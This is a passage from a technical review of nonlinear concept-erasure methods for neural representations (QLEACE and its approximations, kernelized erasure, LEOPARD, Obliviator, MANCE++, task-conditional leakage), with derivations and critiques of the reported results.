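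If so, equalising the variances beforehand should reduce the benefit, so they tried z-scoring the images. The results were ambiguous. After z-scoring, ALF-QLEACE data was harder than LEACE data for the MLP and LeNet to learn from, as the explanation predicts. It was still easier for ConvNeXt, and Swin's results varied too much between runs to tell. Z-scoring is also an incomplete test, because it equalises the variances of individual pixels but leaves the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels.

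### The cost of exact label-free erasure

ALF-QLEACE is approximate because an exact linear eraser that doesn't use labels usually has to discard far more. The exact eraser can keep a direction only if both classes have the same variance along it, though the direction need not be one of the original coordinates. In the example above, x₁ + √8 x₃ has variance 1 + 8 × 2 = 17 in class A and 9 + 8 × 1 = 17 in class B. An exact eraser could therefore keep both this combination and x₂, or two of the three dimensions.

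In general, let D be the difference between two classes' covariance matrices in d dimensions, and let V be the subspace of directions that the eraser keeps. For the edited covariances to match, every pair of directions v and w in V must satisfy

vᵀDw = 0.

This means that D sends every direction in V to one perpendicular to all of V. If V has r dimensions and D has full rank, D maps V onto an r-dimensional subspace of the space perpendicular to V. That space has d − r dimensions, so r ≤ d − r and the eraser can keep at most half of the original dimensions.

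For CIFARNet images, the limit would be 6,144 of 12,288 dimensions. LEACE removes at most nine dimensions for ten classes, and QLEACE removes none because it can rescale each class separately. The limit can be much lower than half. If one class varies more than the other in every direction, as in a one-dimensional example with variances 1 and 9, no combination can cancel the difference, and the eraser has to delete everything. Additional classes add more conditions.

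Quirke and Belrose illustrate ALF-QLEACE with a CIFARNet photograph of a ship from which the method removed 15 dimensions. This made the ship harder to recognise, but 15 dimensions are far too few to equalise covariance matrices that differ in thousands of directions.

### Editing the images directly

The gradient-based method starts with the original images and repeatedly adjusts their pixels to reduce the sum of three penalties, which measure differences between class means, differences between class covariances, and distance from the original images. A sigmoid function keeps every pixel between 0 and 255, whereas QLEACE can push values outside that range. The edited photographs remain easy to recognise. Because the method produces only an edited dataset and not a formula, a new image would need a new optimisation.

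This method increased MDL for every architecture and did not backfire. It generally had a much smaller effect than QLEACE on feedforward networks, although the two had about equal effects on LeNet in the z-scored results. Quirke and Belrose suggest that some quadratic information survived the edit. This is plausible because the optimisation only balances the penalties and does not force the differences to zero. A small difference in a direction with little variance adds almost nothing to the penalty, but a network can amplify that direction and use it. QLEACE also distorts the images more, which could account for part of the gap.

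### Do the approximations backfire?

Quirke and Belrose state that ALF-QLEACE cannot cause backfiring and that the gradient-based method does not cause it. In their conclusion, however, they urge caution because of backfiring in "all of our quadratic concept erasure methods" and recommend LEACE as the reliable way to make a feature harder to learn.

ALF-QLEACE cannot add information about the label, so it cannot backfire in the way that QLEACE does, but it can still make the existing information easier to learn. ConvNeXt's MDL on z-scored images was slightly lower with ALF-QLEACE (4.92) than on unedited data (5.09), whereas erasure is meant to raise it.

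The gradient-based method raised MDL in every reported comparison with unedited data, but it has no guarantee against adding information. The optimisation uses the labels to compute the class means and covariances, so it can alter two identical images differently if they belong to different classes.

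## Other attempts at nonlinear erasure, from kernel methods to 2026

QLEACE stops every quadratic predictor, but it needs the label of each example it edits, and using the label makes backfiring possible. Other researchers have looked for nonlinear erasers that apply the same function to every example, regardless of its label. Most of these methods aim to stop a wider range of predictors than QLEACE does, but they depend on training that is not guaranteed to succeed.

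### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

One way to extend linear erasure is to add nonlinear features to the data, such as squares and products of coordinates, and then erase linearly. A *kernel* computes inner products between such feature vectors without computing the vectors themselves. The degree-two polynomial kernel corresponds to the features a quadratic predictor uses, apart from scaling, and the Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features.

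In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used kernels to erase gender from GloVe word vectors and BERT representations. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender from the kernel features, while also training a projection that deletes one direction of the feature space to make the classifier fail. Computing this exactly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so they approximated the kernel with a limited set of features.

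The projection can produce features that no real point has, for example by changing x₁² but not x₁, a problem QLEACE avoids. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to output points whose features are close to the projected ones. Once trained, the network needs no labels, but it only approximates the intended edit, and there is no closed form.

After linear erasure, a kernel classifier could still identify gender with over 99% accuracy. Kernelized erasure protected against classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels recovered the information. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that exhaustive nonlinear erasure was still an open problem.

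The equal-means theorem explains this result. Linear erasure in a feature space only makes the classes' average features equal. With the degree-two kernel, this is the condition QLEACE meets, so predictors of higher degree may still recover the concept. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) adds that even an adversary using the same features can recover the concept if it combines them nonlinearly.

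### LEOPARD: matching whole distributions with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, used a kernel to measure the difference between classes and made the edit itself linear. Their method, LEOPARD, applies one orthogonal projection to every representation, keeping r dimensions and deleting the rest. It chooses the projection that minimises the *maximum mean discrepancy* between the classes. For two classes, the square of this quantity is

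E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where k is the kernel, a and a′ are independent examples of one class, and b and b′ are independent examples of the other. It equals the squared distance between the classes' average feature vectors. With the degree-two kernel it would be zero whenever the means and covariances agreed. LEOPARD uses Gaussian kernels, for which it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so a value of zero would rule out every predictor.

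LEOPARD learns its projection by gradient descent, which isn't guaranteed to bring the loss to zero. It had trouble removing strong linear signals, so Saillenfest and Lemberger added a version that applies LEACE first. They tested it on BERT representations of about 399,000 biographies, using neural networks to predict gender and profession. The table compares it with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier erasers that train a neural network to spread out the representations within each class.

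| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE + LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE + LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Chance level | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEOPARD hid gender about as well as the methods it was compared with and kept more information about profession. However, gender was harder to learn after FaRM than after LEOPARD, as measured by description length (237 kilobits versus about 193).

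Profession accuracy fell partly because LEOPARD uses one linear map for everyone. An exact eraser of this kind can usually keep at most half the dimensions, or 384 for BERT. LEOPARD kept only 150, and the probe still did slightly better than chance.

LEOPARD's results on other data varied. On GloVe vectors, it reduced the accuracy of a two-way gender probe to 51.8%, while the correlation between the vectors' word similarities and human ratings fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. On tweets in two dialects of English, dialect could still be predicted with 57.2% accuracy (chance is 50%) when LEOPARD kept only 15 dimensions, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM did better on both measures for the tweets, which Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute to the limits of linear projections.

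### Obliviator and the cost of erasure

Akbari and colleagues presented a method called Obliviator at NeurIPS 2025. It replaces the linear projection with a series of neural networks meant to make the representation statistically independent of the concept.

If a representation x and a label z are independent, then no function of x covaries with any function of z. The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) combines these covariances, over the functions that a pair of kernels can express, into one number. With linear functions, HSIC is the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix C, which LEACE sets to zero. With suitable nonlinear kernels, it is zero only when x and z are independent. The estimate from n examples is

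trace(KHLH) / n²,

where K and L hold the kernel values for every pair of representations and every pair of labels, and H subtracts averages.

No formula gives the edit that minimises HSIC, so Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. Train a network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original representation high. If labels for a useful task are available, keep the HSIC with those high as well.
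2. Find functions of the output that covary strongly with the useful information but not with the concept, and use their values as the input to the next round.

Like LEOPARD, Obliviator needs no concept labels for new examples. But Avitan and colleagues point out that its output can have a different number of dimensions from its input, so researchers cannot simply put the edited vector back into the language model and continue the computation. QLEACE's output always has the same number of dimensions as its input.

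Akbari and colleagues measured leakage as the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes. On frozen BERT representations, without task labels, Obliviator brought leakage close to chance on three datasets, while the best competing method stayed 8 to 12 percentage points above it. On fine-tuned BERT with task labels, the gap was 12 to 14 points. This is good evidence that Obliviator works against the probes they tried, but training only lowers a sample estimate of HSIC, which does not prove independence.

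Probing after every round also measured how much useful information was lost as erasure proceeded. When Obliviator had no task labels, task accuracy fell noticeably as the concept became harder to predict. With task labels, it erased race from tweets with little loss of information about sentiment or about whether a tweet mentioned another user. The loss was greater when the erasure data were skewed, for example when 80% of happy tweets but only 20% of sad ones were in African-American English.

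Profession accuracy fell less with the larger models Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek 7B than with BERT. With DeepSeek and task labels, removing gender almost completely reduced profession accuracy only mildly. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off reflects how a model encodes the two concepts and is not necessarily a fact about the world. Some trade-off is unavoidable with any model, though, because gender and profession correlate in these biographies, so a perfect prediction of profession would carry information about gender.

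### MANCE: a partial covariance correction and a nonlinear loop

MANCE, from July 2026, is the closest successor to QLEACE because it treats differences in covariance as a separate target. The full version, MANCE++, has three stages:

1. Apply LEACE to equalise the class means.
2. Subtract one class's covariance matrix from the other's, find the two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and delete those directions from every representation.
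3. Repeatedly train a nonlinear probe for the concept and move each representation in a direction that makes the probe less successful.

The first two stages have closed forms. The second, which Avitan and colleagues call CovMatch, amounts to two rounds of ALF-QLEACE when there are two classes.

Like ALF-QLEACE, CovMatch is approximate, because it leaves the covariance differences in every direction it keeps. The representations in these experiments have between 768 and 5,376 dimensions, so thousands of smaller differences could remain for a quadratic predictor to use. QLEACE would remove them all, but it needs each example's label.

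Avitan and colleagues argue that two eigenvectors are enough for a two-valued concept and that the rest are noise. Two classes can differ in variance along any number of directions, so this is an empirical claim about their data. They report that deleting a third direction did not reduce leakage and began to harm other information, but the table they cite does not vary the number of directions deleted.

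For the third stage, Avitan and colleagues assume that representations of real inputs concentrate near a curved surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the space around it. If so, edits that stay near this surface should do less damage to other concepts. For each representation, MANCE finds the nearest unedited representations and estimates the main directions in which they vary. It moves the representation only along those directions, by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. The loop runs for 60 rounds, with a new probe every eight rounds.

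#### What the covariance step adds

The evaluation covered 119 settings. In 39 of them, Avitan and colleagues erased sycophancy (agreeing with a user's views), gender or safety from the middle layer of each of 13 language models. The other 80 used images of faces, with 40 attributes to erase and two sets of other attributes to preserve. After each erasure, they trained a new neural network to predict the concept. The table gives the networks' accuracy on the language settings, averaged over the 13 models.

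| Concept | Majority class | LEACE | LEACE + CovMatch | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

For sycophancy, deleting two directions removed nearly everything that LEACE had left, which was mostly a difference in variance along a few directions. The effect was largest in Mistral 7B, where accuracy fell from 92.0% to 55.1%, the majority-class rate. Avitan and colleagues credit linear methods with erasing this concept. Iterative nullspace projection came within a point of chance on most models, but LEACE did not.

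CovMatch helped much less with gender, and on the face images it reduced average leakage only from 6.4 to 5.1 points above the majority class. The remaining signal could come from smaller covariance differences or from higher moments. Testing an exact quadratic eraser would distinguish these possibilities, but the experiments did not include one.

One result also casts doubt on the probe. For gender in Gemma 3 12B, the probe's accuracy was at chance after LEACE but rose to 60.6% after CovMatch. A fixed projection cannot add information about the label, so the probe must have missed information about gender that remained after LEACE.

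#### Results for the full method

Avitan and colleagues compared erasers while limiting how much accuracy could fall on a related task, such as predicting profession after erasing gender. With a limit of three points, MANCE++ left no leakage on average in the 37 of 39 language settings where it stayed within the limit. Obliviator left an average of 4.0 points. For gender, with a limit of five points, MANCE++ brought the probe to chance on 12 of 13 models and Obliviator on none. This is consistent with Obliviator's own results, because Akbari and colleagues continued erasing until the probe was near chance, however much accuracy on the related task fell.

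The covariance step did not always help. With the three-point limit, adding it to LEACE and the loop reduced average leakage from 1.0 points to zero. With a one-point limit, adding it left leakage about the same (1.4 points without the step and 1.6 with it) but reduced the number of settings within the limit from 38 to 33.

Other details make the comparison less certain. Avitan and colleagues chose the best round of each iterative method using the test data, which favours methods with many rounds. Their tables are also inconsistent about Obliviator. One shows it meeting the one-point limit in 13 of 39 settings, and another shows it doing so in all 39.

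To test the manifold hypothesis, they ran the loop without restricting its direction. The unrestricted loop left 6 to 10 points of leakage and exceeded the limits more often. It also used a single step size instead of individual ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of direction.

MANCE++ took about eight minutes to fit on one GPU, compared with four seconds for LEACE. Applying MANCE++ to a new example requires finding the example's neighbours but not knowing its label. The table compares the methods with QLEACE.

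| Method | Guards against | Label needed for new examples | Closed form | Effect on other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLEACE | All quadratic predictors, on the fitting data | Yes | Yes, apart from an iterative search for the target | Smallest edit that meets the guarantee; keeps all dimensions |
| Kernelized erasure | Predictors with the same kernel, approximately | No | No | Rebuilds each vector approximately |
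| LEOPARD | Most of the nonlinear signal in tests | No | No | Deletes many dimensions |
| Obliviator | Nonlinear probes in tests | No | No | Small loss with task labels, often larger without |
| MANCE++ | Nonlinear probes in most tests | No | First two stages only | Small loss on the tasks measured |

### Informal results from 2026

d_model, a group that builds training environments for AI agents, asked language-model agents to invent erasure algorithms. It reports that the results beat LEACE against nonlinear probes while keeping the edits just as precise. Its summary on the forum LessWrong gives no figures. LEACE is also an easy method to beat on this measure, since it makes no attempt to remove nonlinear information.

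In a comment below the summary, a reader describes a rare use of quadratic erasure to study what a model relies on. The reader first removed the difference in means between two kinds of protein structure, helices and strands, from ESM-2, a protein language model. A further ablation inspired by QLEACE caused a 2% drop in the likelihood the model gave to the correct amino acids. The reader concluded that the model uses the shapes of the two classes' distributions as well as their means. This is one informal result, and the reader mentions no control edit of the same size, which might also have lowered the likelihood.

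### Leakage within task groups

All the erasers above are meant to hide a concept across the whole dataset. He et al. showed in November 2026 that this can leave the concept visible among examples that share a task label. Their main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

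A score that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise averages 0.88 among images with a tube and 0.11 among images without one. An eraser could equalise the averages by lowering the score of every image with a tube by 0.77. But among images with the same diagnosis, those with a tube would then score 0.77 lower, so anyone who knew the diagnosis could identify them. QLEACE would make almost the same edit, because the scores in the two groups have similar variances.

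Even perfect nonlinear erasure cannot avoid this. He and colleagues proved that if the task and the attribute correlate, a representation that is independent of the attribute but still informative about the task must reveal something about the attribute once the task label is known. This can also happen without correlation. If the task label and attribute are independent coin flips and the representation records only whether they match, the representation alone reveals nothing about the attribute, but combined with the task label it reveals the attribute completely.

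They measured leakage by the probability that an attacker's score ranks a random image with a tube above one without, so 0.5 is chance. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.771 within diagnosis groups, compared with 0.870 before erasure. The common check of comparing an attacker who has only the erased representations with the diagnosis alone would have missed this leakage. That attacker scored 0.804 across all images, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the representations seemed to add nothing.

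He and colleagues also proposed task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which equalises the attribute groups' means within each task class. It left about as much leakage within diagnosis groups as LEACE did (0.767), but a linear classifier was better at detecting a collapsed lung, scoring 0.865 compared with 0.731 after LEACE and 0.907 before erasure. The similar leakage suggests that most of what remained was nonlinear and would have survived any linear eraser. The same was true of 85 pairs of facial attributes, where LEACE left over 90% of the leakage within task groups. He and colleagues did not test a nonlinear eraser.

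A quadratic version of TC-LEACE would give images with and without a tube the same mean and covariance within each diagnosis. It would need the tube and diagnosis labels for every new image, and enough images with each combination of labels to estimate a covariance matrix. Only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung, while the representations have 768 dimensions.
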